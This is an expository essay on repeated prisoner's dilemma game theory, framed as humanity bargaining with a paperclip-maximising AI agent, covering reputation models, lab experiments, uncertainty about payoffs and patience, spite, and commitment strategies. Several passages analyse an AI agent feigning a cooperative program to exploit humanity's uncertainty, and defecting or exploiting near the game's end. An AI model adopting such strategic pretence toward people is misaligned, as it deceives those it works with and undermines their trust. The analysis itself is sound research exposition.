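Cooperation can be rational even when humanity has no doubt about the agent's program, as long as the agent is unsure of this. Suppose humanity has read the program and knows that the agent is a rational paperclip maximiser, but the agent is not sure that humanity has read it. As far as the agent knows, humanity may still think that the program could be tit for tat, so the agent has a reason to imitate tit for tat. Humanity knows that the agent is imitating, but also knows that it will do better by acting as if it didn't, because the agent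 will then go on cooperating.

Kreps and colleagues model this with three possible states of the world. In the first, the agent is the tit-for-tat type. In the second and third, it is rational, but humanity knows this only in the third. The agent knows its own type but can't distinguish the second state from the third. They report that the same qualitative results hold even if the third state is almost certain.

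In a fourth state, the agent also knows that humanity knows the agent is rational. Humanity cannot distinguish this state from the third, so it isn't sure that the agent knows this. The agent knows that pretending to be the tit-for-tat type convinces nobody, but it keeps pretending because humanity may think the agent still expects the pretence to work. One can keep adding states like this forever. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as it isn't common knowledge that the agent is not the tit-for-tat type.

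Oddly, humanity might want to keep quiet if it discovers that the agent is a ruthless maximiser. While the discovery stays private, the two can go on cooperating for a long time. But if humanity publishes the agent's source code, the agent's rationality becomes common knowledge, step 1 applies, and both sides defect for the rest of the game. Kreps and colleagues only sketch these cases and don't calculate how long the game would have to be. If the remaining doubt is tiny and several levels removed, 100 rounds may well be too few.

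Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation rational. *Cooperation in repeated games* (Neyman, 1999) assumes that the players know each other's payoffs but may not know the exact number of rounds, T. They always know T to within a fixed margin. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, they know that they both know it, and so on through εT levels. The actual length also differs from its average by only an exponentially small amount. For a game of 100 rounds and an ε of 5%, the knowledge would go five levels deep, whereas the backward induction from round 100 to round 1 needs 99. Neyman proved that even such a small gap in the players' knowledge makes cooperation possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Every other outcome that the folk theorem covers is also possible, so his result does not predict that players will cooperate. Model 1 gives a more definite result, since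 step 7 applies to all its sequential equilibria.

Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012), in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*, tested a cruder version of this idea in the laboratory. They gave one player the true length of the game and the other the true length minus five, without telling either which number they had. A player who receives the number 100 knows that the game will last either 100 or 105 rounds. But if it lasts 105, the other player has received 105 and must allow for 110, and a player who believes 110 is possible must allow for an opponent who thinks 115 is possible. Both players know that the game will end, and each knows that the other knows, but they have no commonly known last round from which to start a backward induction. Permanent defection and cooperation until the second-last round are then both equilibrium outcomes. Many participants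 cooperated.

### Why tit for tat?

Kreps and colleagues chose tit for tat as the odd program that humanity might be facing because it is simple and had just won Axelrod's tournament. But the result depends heavily on this choice. Suppose humanity instead gives the same 10% chance to a program that always cooperates. Humanity would defect against this program because it never retaliates, so a rational agent gains nothing by imitating it. Cooper and colleagues note that reputation building has no basis here. Both sides therefore defect for all 100 rounds, even though the possible program is friendlier than tit for tat.

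Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) extended this idea in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. They proved that, for any pair of average payoffs that the folk theorem allows in a game without a known end, and any probability above zero that a player is "crazy", one can design a crazy type for which a long enough finite game has a sequential equilibrium with almost exactly those averages.

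The crazy type follows the desired pattern of play as long as everybody else does, and defects for good once anyone departs from it. A rational player who departs from the pattern gains a few points at once, then gets P in every later round. Following the pattern might lose the player a few points if the other player is rational and defects, but it gives some chance of facing the crazy type and earning more than P for the rest of the game. That chance is worth more when more rounds remain, so in a long game both players follow the pattern until some fixed number of rounds before the end.

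In the earlier example of an unequal bargain, the agent defects in every third round and humanity averages 1⅓ per round. Suppose each side gives a 10% chance to the other being a program that accepts only this arrangement. If humanity breaks the pattern, it gets at most 3 in that round and 1 in each later round. If it goes along, it has at least a 10% chance of averaging 1⅓ until the end. Even under worst-case assumptions, humanity does better by going along while roughly 90 or more rounds remain. In a 1,000-round game, humanity would therefore let the agent exploit it in this way for about 910 rounds, even if the agent is in fact an ordinary paperclip maximiser.

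The theory of Kreps and colleagues therefore predicts that rational players will imitate a program that their opponents consider possible if they would profit from doing so. Whether they cooperate depends on the prior, the probabilities that players give to the various programs before the game starts. Fudenberg and Maskin suggested that one could still argue for or against an equilibrium by asking whether the irrational type behind it is plausible.

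That answer seems reasonable, but it requires studying actual opponents, not just game theory. Tit for tat and grim trigger are short programs that many people have written. A program that defects in exactly every third round looks contrived by comparison, though a designer who wants more paperclips would have an obvious reason to write it. Humanity would have to know something about how people build such agents before it could say which doubt is sensible.

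Doubt about types may also be unnecessary. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) derives cooperation in a finite game from a restriction on how players can depart from grim trigger. Each player follows it with a single probability that applies in every round, so nobody can be perfectly reliable for 99 rounds and then defect in the last. A player who is slightly unreliable is about as likely to slip first in round 1 as in round 100. Such a slip gains T − R once and then costs R − P in each remaining round, which on average is about half the game. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium in a game of H rounds if

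(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, three rounds are enough. The restriction might suit an agent whose errors are unrelated to the round number, but it doesn't suit one that can count 100 rounds and plan accordingly.

### Experiments with a tit-for-tat computer

In a laboratory experiment, Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, set part of the prior directly by varying the chance that a subject's opponent was a computer playing tit for tat. The payoffs in each round were 12, 7, 4 and 0. One group played 20 games of ten rounds each, with the same human partner throughout a game. Two other groups did the same, except that each game had a chance of being against the computer, 50% in one group and 0.1% in the other. A fourth group played 200 single rounds, always with a new partner, so that nobody could build a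 reputation.

The arithmetic from the start of this section gives a rough estimate of the doubt a player would need here. In a ten-round game with these payoffs, opening with cooperation beats always defecting if the chance of facing tit for tat is above 4/31, or about 13%.

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) summarises the results. Subjects with a 50% chance of meeting the computer cooperated significantly more than any other group, and those who met a new partner every round cooperated significantly less. By the end of the session, subjects in all three groups that played ten-round games cooperated more than 60% of the time in round 1. Their cooperation rate stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the last. Among subjects who kept changing partners, the cooperation rate was under 30% in the last ten of their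 200 rounds.

This is good evidence that doubt about the opponent affects cooperation, since the experimenters changed the doubt and cooperation changed with it. The pattern within a game is also roughly as expected, with cooperation early and a collapse at the end. Subjects with fixed human partners and those with a 50% chance of meeting the computer also learned to cooperate for longer. In both groups, the first defection came on average before round 2 in the first game and after round 5 in the last. If these subjects had been learning backward induction, they should have started defecting earlier as they gained experience.

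In an earlier experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker, however, players planned to defect sooner as they gained experience. According to Embrey and colleagues, the round in which they intended to start defecting fell from 9.2 in their 13th game to 7.4 in their 25th. The two experiments used different payoffs and measured the first defection differently, so it is hard to say which is more typical.

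Some of Andreoni and Miller's other results fit the theory less well. The group with a 0.1% chance of meeting the computer cooperated about as much as the group with no computer, and the difference was not statistically significant. A doubt of one in a thousand is much too small to explain cooperation in a ten-round game, so these subjects must have had some other reason to expect cooperation. Reputation building also can't explain why some people who changed partners after every round, and so had no reputation to protect, kept cooperating through all 200 rounds.

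Andreoni and Miller attributed the cooperation among their subjects to "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that people bring into the laboratory. In a later survey, *Altruism in Experiments*, Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2007) wrote that about 20% of subjects would have to be altruistic to explain it. If so, the selfish subjects were right to believe that they might meet a cooperator. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, the doubt has the same effect even if no such player exists, as long as the players believe that one might. But whether the belief is accurate matters for the objection that the priors are arbitrary. Andreoni and Miller found that their subjects' beliefs about how common altruists are may have matched the actual frequency, which suggests that the prior came from experience with other people.

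Cooper and colleagues found only partial support for the reputation theory when they compared 20 single rounds against different opponents with two games of ten rounds. Cooperation was higher in the ten-round games, as the theory predicts, but it declined much more slowly within a game than predicted. Individual subjects' choices didn't match the predicted pattern either. They estimated that 12 to 13% of their subjects were altruists, and concluded that neither reputation nor altruism alone could account for the results.

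Cox, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *Revealed Reputations in Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, tried to remove the doubt. They used Andreoni and Miller's payoffs, but one player moved first in each round and the other replied. Before some of the games, the first mover could see how the second mover had behaved in earlier ones. A first mover who sees a record of last-round betrayals is unlikely to mistake the second mover for a tit-for-tat program, so the theory predicts less cooperation, but Embrey and colleagues report that cooperation increased.

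Cox and colleagues explained this by supposing that players reason much less deeply than the theory assumes. Each player has a rough idea of how long the other will keep cooperating, plays tit for tat until some chosen round and then defects for good. Such players don't consider what the opponent believes about them, or whether the opponent is imitating anyone. Embrey and colleagues describe a similar finding by John Kagel and Peter McGee, who had teams of two agree on each move so that they could read the teams' discussions. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round earlier, without considering that the opponents might be doing the same.

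In a study by Mao and colleagues, also covered in Embrey and colleagues' summary, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games each over 20 weekdays. At first, defection began earlier as people played more games, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never defected first, even when this cost them a good deal of money. There is some sign that language models also cooperate strategically. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes one pattern in their endgame play as consistent with the reputation-building equilibrium.

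The simpler kind of reasoning leads humanity to behave in much the same way as the elaborate kind. Suppose humanity thinks that the agent will play tit for tat for a while and then defect for good, and that the switch is equally likely to come in any of the 100 rounds. By delaying its own first defection by one round, humanity gains a point if the agent is still cooperating two rounds later and loses a point if the agent switches before then. Humanity therefore does best to cooperate for the first 96 or 97 rounds, and it can work this out without knowing what the agent expects humanity to do.

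## Does doubt about the opponent's utility function have the same effect?

In their second model, Kreps and colleagues found that doubt about one player's payoffs isn't enough by itself to produce cooperation in a game of known length. Suppose humanity now trusts the agent's program to pursue whatever the agent values, but doesn't know what that is. The agent might be an ordinary paperclip maximiser, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, or it might be the partner described earlier, which counts a paperclip gained by betrayal as half, so that its payoffs are 1.5, 2, 1 and 0. The finding applies here even though the partner prefers mutual cooperation to a successful defection, which makes it look like a better prospect than a tit-for-tat program.

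### When only the agent's payoffs are in doubt

Suppose everyone knows that humanity's payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and that both sides choose simultaneously in each of the 100 rounds. In round 100, defecting earns humanity one point more than cooperating, whatever the agent does, and there is no later round for the choice to affect. Humanity therefore defects, regardless of what has happened so far and what it believes about the agent.

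The agent can work this out. An ordinary paperclip maximiser gets 1 by defecting against a defector and 0 by cooperating. So does the partner, because its unusual preference matters only when humanity cooperates. Both therefore defect in round 100.

Nothing in round 99 can change that, so the same two steps apply there and, by backward induction, in every earlier round. Each side finishes with 100.

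This argument does not depend on how likely the agent is to be the partner. Even if humanity were 95% or completely sure that it is, both players would still defect in all 100 rounds. A reputation for being the partner does not help the agent, because humanity would defect against a partner in the last round anyway. A reputation for playing tit for tat would be useful, because humanity would then expect the agent to copy humanity's round 99 move in round 100.

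Kreps and colleagues state the result for any doubt about one player's single-round payoffs. For example, an agent that would rather be exploited than defect against a defector would cooperate in every round, and humanity would exploit it every time. However, the proof also requires every possible agent to have a definite preference about how to reply to defection. An agent indifferent to every outcome could play tit for tat, and humanity's move in round 99 would then again affect the agent's next move.

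Of Dagon's two doubts, only the one about the agent's program can stop the backward induction here by itself. Doubt about the utility function is not enough, whichever player it concerns. If the agent is known to be an ordinary paperclip maximiser and only humanity's payoffs are in doubt, both sides still defect throughout.

### When each side doubts the other

The proof relied on the agent being certain that humanity would defect in round 100. An agent that had read about experiments with people might well doubt this. *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (Dijkstra and van Assen, 2016) cites evidence that subjects rate mutual cooperation above successful cheating.

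If each side thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has the partner's payoffs, the equilibrium described earlier for a 10% doubt about grim trigger still works, with partners in place of the grim-trigger players. After 99 rounds of unbroken cooperation, the chance that the other player is a partner is again 80%. A partner who cooperates in round 100 can expect 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, while defecting would bring 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. Its single-round payoffs alone are therefore enough to make the partner cooperate in the last round, and it also does better to cooperate in every earlier round.

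Kreps and colleagues describe the same general pattern. Each side cooperates until the last few rounds. If one side defects earlier, the other takes this as proof that the defector has ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and both defect from then on.

Permanent defection is an equilibrium too. If each side expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is the best reply for partners and ordinary players alike, even if each side is certain that the other is a partner. In a single round, a partner who gives probability x to the other side cooperating expects 2x from cooperating and 1.5x + (1 − x) from defecting, so it cooperates only if x is at least 2/3. Kreps and colleagues call such cooperation "boot-strapping" because it happens only if each side supposes that the other will cooperate. A tit-for-tat program opens with cooperation whatever anyone expects, so a small suspicion of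 tit for tat forces cooperation in a long enough game, while doubts about payoffs only allow it.

Kreps and colleagues say that cooperation isn't guaranteed, though they mention the argument that sensible players would settle on the equilibrium that is better for both.

Dijkstra and van Assen show how much this problem can reduce cooperation. In their model, each player gets a private bonus from mutual cooperation, on top of payoffs that everyone knows. In one example, three quarters of the players have a large enough bonus to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. When players move simultaneously in a single round, everyone defects in one symmetric equilibrium. In the other, only half of the players cooperate, because another quarter would prefer mutual cooperation but are too unsure that the other player will cooperate.

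Repeating the game can increase cooperation. In another example, where the bonus can also be negative, nobody cooperates if the game lasts a single round. But if the same two players meet for two rounds, there is an equilibrium in which nearly half of all players cooperate in the first. Some of them would rather exploit a cooperator, and cooperate only to keep the other player cooperating in round 2. A player therefore can't reliably tell from the early rounds whether the other prefers mutual cooperation. Dijkstra and van Assen proved that, under the trigger strategies they studied, games of more than two rounds have no equilibrium in which every player who prefers mutual cooperation cooperates throughout and everyone else defects from the start.

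Taking turns also helps. When the second player sees the first player's move before replying, every first mover in Dijkstra and van Assen's first example cooperates, and so do three quarters of the second movers. Taking turns would also change the one-sided result, provided humanity moves first. If humanity cooperates in round 100, a partner will cooperate in reply, since it prefers 2 to 1.5. Humanity then expects 2 times the probability that the agent is a partner, compared with 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate if that probability is above 1/2. If humanity moves second, everyone knows that it will defect in round 100 whatever the agent has done.

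### Games with no known end

One-sided doubt does much less damage when there is no last round. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and humanity plays grim trigger. The agent's payoffs for mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited are 2, 1 and 0, but humanity does not know T, the agent's payoff for exploiting humanity.

If the agent always cooperates, it gets 2 in every round, which is worth 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20. If it defects at once, it gets T now and 1 in every later round. The later rounds are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 9, so defecting brings T + 9. Cooperation is at least as good for the agent when

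20 ≥ T + 9, or T ≤ 11.

Humanity can therefore deter the agent without knowing T, as long as it is sure T is no higher than 11. An ordinary paperclip maximiser has a T of 3, far below this limit.

The figure of 11 depends on the other payoffs. Grim trigger deters the agent only if its one-time gain from defecting, T − R, is at most nine times what it loses in each later round, R − P. An agent that gets only 1.1 from mutual cooperation loses very little when cooperation breaks down, so grim trigger would not deter it even if its T were 3.

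A real experiment can leave a similar margin. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people and AI playing the repeated dilemma, uses payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.8. With those numbers, grim trigger would deter an opponent even if its temptation payoff were as high as 82 instead of 37.

But the threat works only if the agent expects humanity to carry out its side of the strategy. An agent that expects humanity to defect regardless will defect too, however low its T. Suppose humanity thinks that the agent either plays grim trigger, with probability p, or always defects. The discounted totals are:

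| Humanity's strategy | Against grim trigger | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 20 | 9 |
| Always defect | 12 | 10 |

Opening with cooperation gains 8 points against a grim-trigger player and loses 1 point against a constant defector. If p is the probability of facing the grim-trigger player, cooperation is the better opening when 8p > 1 − p, or p > 1/9. Humanity has no safer way to find out which opponent it faces, because defecting first would set off the trigger. With the payoffs in *Playing Against the Machine*, the same calculation gives a threshold of 17/62, or about 27%.

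Agents that learn during the game won't necessarily end up cooperating either. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studied agents that update their beliefs about their opponents and eventually respond almost as well as possible. Under certain conditions, including that an agent's initial beliefs do not rule out its opponent's actual strategy, play comes close to some Nash equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game, and permanent defection is one such equilibrium. The result holds even if the agents have to learn their own payoffs as they play.

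A more general result suggests that one-sided doubt about payoffs usually changes little when both players are equally patient. Cripps and Thomas (2000), in *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information*, studied games in which one player is almost certain of the other's payoffs. If the doubt is small enough, both players are patient enough and the game meets a technical condition, nearly all the average payoffs that the folk theorem allows can still occur in equilibrium.

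The result changes if the player with private information is far more patient than the other. In one of Cripps and Thomas's examples, which is not a prisoner's dilemma, that player's lowest average payoff in equilibrium is 3/4 if its payoffs are known. A small doubt about them can raise this minimum to as much as 9/4 if the player is extremely patient, but leaves it close to 3/4 if both players are equally patient. A very patient agent could therefore benefit a lot from humanity's uncertainty.

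### When patience is unknown

Both sides may know the chance of another round, but how much each cares about later payoffs may be private. Humanity's patience determines how likely the AI must be to cooperate before humanity should risk cooperating. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of δ for humanity, the required probability is (1 − δ)/δ, which is 1/9 when δ is 0.9, 1/4 when it is 0.8 and 1/99 when it is 0.99.

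The agent's patience determines whether grim trigger can deter it. The highest T that humanity can deter is (2 − δ)/(1 − δ), where δ is now the agent's discount factor. This limit falls from 11 at δ = 0.9 to 6 at δ = 0.8 and 3 at δ = 0.5. With a known discount factor of 0.9, humanity can therefore open with cooperation against a paperclip maximiser of unknown patience if it assigns a probability above 1/9 to the agent's discount factor being at least 1/2. This assumes that the agent expects humanity to cooperate.

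Doubt on both sides is more harmful than doubt on one side. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, worked out when players who know only their own patience can cooperate by playing grim trigger. Each player must be patient enough and think it likely enough that the other will cooperate. Whether the other will cooperate depends in turn on what the other believes about the first player, and so on.

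Maor and Solan's theorem implies that nobody cooperates under the paperclip payoffs if each side's discount factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Half of all players are patient enough to cooperate with someone who is certain to cooperate. But a player who expects cooperation from only half of the others needs a discount factor of at least 2/3 to cooperate. Only a third of players are that patient, which raises the requirement to 3/4, then to 4/5, and so on until nobody cooperates. Their own payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 make cooperation more attractive, and with them the requirement stops rising at 1/2, so half of the players cooperate.

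Doubt may prevent cooperation even when each player knows the other's discount factor very accurately. Suppose each knows that the other's discount factor is within 0.01 of their own, but not whether it is higher or lower. A player just above 1/2 needs to be almost certain that the other will cooperate, yet there is nearly an even chance that the other is below 1/2 and will defect. The player therefore defects, which gives players with slightly higher discount factors a reason to defect as well. By the method in one of Maor and Solan's examples, this continues up to a discount factor of 2/3, and a smaller margin of error doesn't help. If the players had common knowledge of their discount factors, 1/2 would be enough for cooperation.

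An opening signal can sometimes overcome the problem. Suppose humanity thinks there is only a 5% chance that the agent is patient, which is too low for humanity to risk cooperating first. In a strategy adapted from another example in Maor and Solan, humanity can defect in round 1 and see what the agent does. If the agent cooperates, both sides ignore round 1 and play grim trigger from round 2. Otherwise, both sides defect for good.

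An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would get nothing in round 1 if it cooperated while humanity defected, but cooperation from round 2 is worth 0.9 × 20, or 18, compared with 10 from permanent defection. An agent that cooperated once and then betrayed humanity in round 2 would lose one paperclip in round 1 and gain two in round 2. That is worthwhile only if its discount factor is above 1/2, so an agent with a lower discount factor would not imitate a patient one. Humanity risks nothing, since it defects in round 1 anyway, but the plan works only if both sides expect the signal and understand it.

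Pęski (2014), in *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting*, found that in a large class of games with patient players, equilibria like this one, in which players reveal information only finitely many times, can come close to every possible equilibrium payoff.

A single number may not describe how patient present AI models are. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports an experiment in which models chose between $1,000 now and other amounts after delays of up to 60 months. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fit a hyperbolic curve, in which the weight on the future falls quickly at first and then more slowly, whereas a constant discount factor would make it fall by the same proportion each month. In similar tests described in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't show the expected pattern of waiting more often when the reward was larger or the delay shorter. *EconEvals*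 (2025) proposes a test of patience with a reliability score, to separate a consistent tendency from noise.

These findings make it risky to infer an agent's discount factor from a few of its choices, but they are less relevant to the paperclip game. The tests concerned money over months or years, while an AI could play 100 rounds in minutes, so the chance of another round probably matters more than how the agent discounts delay. Humanity also doesn't need to know the exact shape of the agent's discounting, because grim trigger deters the agent if the total weight it puts on all later rounds is at least (T − R)/(R − P). With a constant discount factor of 0.9, that total is 9.

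### An agent that prefers mutual defection

All of these methods assume that the agent gets more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, which is false for an agent that wants as few human lives saved as possible. If each million lives saved counts as −1, this agent gets −2 from mutual cooperation and −1 from mutual defection, and it can always secure at least −1 by defecting. It therefore has no reason to accept a promise to cooperate for as long as it does, however patient it is. No other bargain can work either, since any outcome that saves more than a million lives per round is worse for this agent than mutual defection.

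In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. They suggest that training could produce it, for example by selecting the agents that score highest relative to their competitors. In the paperclip game, an agent that cared only about its lead over humanity would get 0 from both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. It would lose nothing when cooperation broke down, so grim trigger could not deter it from defecting, even if its discount factor were close to 1.

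Humanity might still strike an unequal bargain with some agents of this kind. Suppose the agent's payoffs are 3, 0.9, 1 and 0, so that it slightly prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Under the earlier bargain that lets the agent defect in every third round, it averages 1.6 and humanity 1⅓, and both do better than they would by defecting forever. Vengefulness, which Macé and colleagues also count as spite, need not prevent cooperation either. A vengeful agent may be willing to cooperate until someone wrongs it, though humanity would have to be careful not to defect by accident.

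Humanity can cooperate without first ruling out that the agent is spiteful. An agent that can't be persuaded to cooperate is equivalent to a constant defector. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent otherwise plays grim trigger, humanity does better by opening with cooperation as long as the probability of a constant defector is below 8/9.

The table below compares the main cases in which both sides move simultaneously. In every row but the last, the players have, or are thought likely to have, the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. "Possible" means that some equilibria involve cooperation and others don't.

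| What is in doubt | Length of the game | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Known | Impossible |
| Nothing | No known end | Possible if both discount factors are at least 1/2 |
| Whether the agent's program is tit for tat | Known | Assured in all but a limited number of rounds, if the game is long enough |
| The agent's payoffs | Known | Impossible |
| Both sides' payoffs | Known | Possible until near the end |
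| The agent's payoffs | No known end | Possible if both sides are patient enough |
| Both sides' patience | No known end | Possible for some beliefs, but can unravel completely |
| Nothing, but the agent prefers mutual defection | Either | Steady mutual cooperation is impossible |

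## Which strategy should one announce when only a range of utility functions is known?

So far, neither side has been able to show the other its strategy. Suppose that before round 1 humanity can hand its moves to a program it cannot change later, and let the agent read that program. The agent then chooses the response that is best for itself. Game theorists call binding oneself in this way "commitment" and the arrangement a Stackelberg game, with humanity as the leader and the agent as the follower. The leader has to find the strategy that leaves it best off once the follower has responded.

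In a single round, an announcement gains nothing, because the agent defects whatever humanity has promised. Over 100 rounds it can gain a great deal. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2022), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, give a general method for two players who know each other's payoffs. The leader announces a schedule of moves for both sides and threatens to hold the follower to its minimum for the rest of the game if it ever departs from the schedule. The follower's worst rounds come first and its best ones last. For the paperclip game, such a schedule could look like this:

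| Rounds | Humanity | Agent | Humanity's points | Agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | Defects | Cooperates | 150 | 0 |
| 51–99 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 98 | 98 |
| 100 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | 248 | 101 |

An agent that refuses from the start collects 100 paperclips, one fewer than it gets by going along with humanity's announced strategy. By round 50, refusing would lose it 50 paperclips, since it expects 101 more if it cooperates and 51 if it doesn't. In round 99 it expects 5 from cooperating and 4 from defecting, because humanity has promised to let it defect in round 100 without punishment. No announcement could earn humanity more than 250.

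Humanity would rather break that last promise, since defecting in round 100 would gain it a point. If the agent thought humanity could still change its mind, it would no longer have a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the backward induction would start again. Humanity earns 248 instead of 100 only because it has tied its own hands. (An agent that ties its hands first can do the same to humanity.)

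### How much to demand

The last round matters little in a long game, so it is simpler to work with long-run averages. Let humanity demand that the agent always cooperate, while humanity itself defects in a fraction f of the rounds. If the agent ever defects, humanity defects forever. An agent that accepts gets 2 in the rounds when humanity cooperates and 0 in the others, which averages 2 − 2f. An agent that refuses gets P, its payoff from mutual defection. It therefore accepts if

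2 − 2f ≥ P.

If the agent accepts, humanity gets 2(1 − f) + 3f, or 2 + f. When P is known to be 1, the best demand is f = 1/2, which gives humanity 2.5. The agent is then indifferent between accepting and refusing, but humanity could make it prefer to accept by demanding very slightly less.

Now suppose P could also be 1.6, perhaps because the agent has some use for the leftovers when a deal fails. Humanity thinks the two values are equally likely.

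| Demand | Humanity's average if P = 1 | Humanity's average if P = 1.6 | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1/2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| f = 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The agent with the higher P rejects the bold demand, and humanity gets mutual defection. Both agents accept the cautious demand. If p is the probability that P is 1, the bold demand is better only when 2.5p + (1 − p) is greater than 2.2, so p has to be above 0.8. The result is nearly the same in the 100-round game. The schedule above earns 248 or 100, an average of 174 if the two agents are equally likely, while a schedule with only 20 rounds of exploitation at the start earns 218 from either agent.

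Doubt about the agent's utility function therefore limits how much humanity should ask for, because asking for slightly too much loses the whole deal, while asking for slightly too little only reduces humanity's payoff a little. If P is uniformly distributed between 1 and 1.6, f = 0.2 is still the best demand of this kind, although nearly every possible agent would have accepted more.

If humanity doesn't know R and S either, the condition for acceptance becomes f ≤ (R − P)/(R − S), where R, P and S are the agent's payoffs. Humanity doesn't need to know the agent's T, because a single successful betrayal makes no difference to a long-run average.

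### Letting the agent choose

Humanity can also announce several schedules and let the agent pick one. Suppose that the agent either has the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 or prizes betrayal and has payoffs of 8, 2, 1.6 and 0. Humanity offers two schedules, and the agent indicates its choice by its first move:

- Humanity defects in half the rounds, and the agent always cooperates.
- In every fifth round, humanity cooperates and the agent may defect. In all the others, humanity defects and the agent cooperates.

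The usual agent gets 1 from the first schedule and 0.6 from the second, so it picks the first. The other agent gets 1 from the first and 1.6 from the second, so it picks the second. Humanity averages 2.5 or 2.4, depending on which agent it faces, and doesn't need to guess which one that is. The best single schedule that both agents would accept would give humanity only 2.32.

Offering a choice works here because the two agents value a betrayal differently, so humanity can allow a betrayal in exchange for something from the agent that wants it more. A choice doesn't help with the earlier pair of agents, who disagree only about the value of mutual defection. To offer something that only one of them wants, humanity would have to defect too.

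*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory. In its model, as in Harsanyi's, the opponent's type is drawn at random from a list before the game begins, and the learner knows the list and the probability of each type. The types differ only in their payoffs. The learner announces an algorithm, meaning a strategy for the whole game. The opponent, which knows its own type, then chooses the sequence of moves that gives it the highest total payoff.

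Algorithms are hard to search through, so the analysis is based on what each algorithm lets the opponent bring about. In the paperclip game, one can sum up a long stretch of play by the share of rounds that ended in each of the four outcomes. These shares determine both sides' average payoffs. An algorithm's menu is the set of all such summaries that the opponent can produce in the long run, and a rational opponent picks its favourite.

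If humanity announces tit for tat, the agent can cooperate throughout, defect throughout, or alternate, so that the two sides exploit each other in turn. Any other way of playing amounts to a mixture of these in the long run. The usual paperclip maximiser cooperates throughout and gets 2. The agent that values a betrayal at 8 does better by alternating, which gives it 4 and humanity 1.5. Tit for tat is therefore a poor strategy to announce if humanity thinks it may be facing such an agent.

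*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, introduced the idea of menus and works out which ones are possible. A closed, convex set of outcomes is the menu of some algorithm exactly when, for every mix of moves the opponent might play, the learner has a reply that keeps the result inside the set. Humanity can't offer a menu containing only its favourite outcome, because if the agent defects, no reply leads to that outcome. But humanity can add any outcome to a menu that is already possible. In the example with two schedules, humanity defects permanently against an agent that refuses both, and the schedules are additions to the menu.

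### Finding the best menu

The learner can find the best menu without describing all of it, by deciding which outcome each type should choose. With two types in the paperclip game, this means choosing eight numbers, four shares for each type. The difficulty is ensuring that some algorithm can offer these outcomes without also letting a type do something it prefers to its intended outcome.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues solve this problem completely for no-regret algorithms. An algorithm's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single move in every round, against the same moves by the opponent. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee is attractive because it holds even if the opponent is not on the list.

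But ordinary no-regret algorithms can be exploited. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a game in which a leader can average at most 0 with any fixed strategy. Against many standard no-regret learners, the leader can average about 1 by playing one move for the first half of the game and another for the second. These learners choose moves based on total payoffs since round 1, so they adapt too late. No-swap-regret algorithms meet the stricter condition that they also couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one move with another. They can't be exploited this way, and they all have the same menu.

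The optimal no-regret algorithm uses a no-swap-regret algorithm as its threat. The opponent picks one of the outcomes on offer and both sides follow a schedule that produces it. If the opponent departs from the schedule, the learner switches to the no-swap-regret algorithm for good. To find the outcomes, the learner solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, with three sets of constraints:

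1. Each outcome must leave the learner without regret.
2. Each type must like its own outcome at least as much as those meant for the other types.
3. Each type must like its own outcome at least as much as anything it could get against the threat.

The time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of moves and types, so a computer can handle quite large problems. Both sides can gain from the extra offers. In one example with a single type of opponent, a no-swap-regret algorithm by itself earns the learner 3 and the opponent 1. Adding one outcome to the menu raises these to 5 and 2.

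But this result is useless for the paperclip game. Defecting always beats cooperating by one point within a round, so humanity's regret is one point for every round in which it cooperated, and a no-regret algorithm can cooperate only in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. The usual agent's best response is to defect, so humanity ends up with 1 instead of 2.5. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate for 100 rounds have a regret of 100 points each, which is absurd because neither could have collected those points without the other retaliating.

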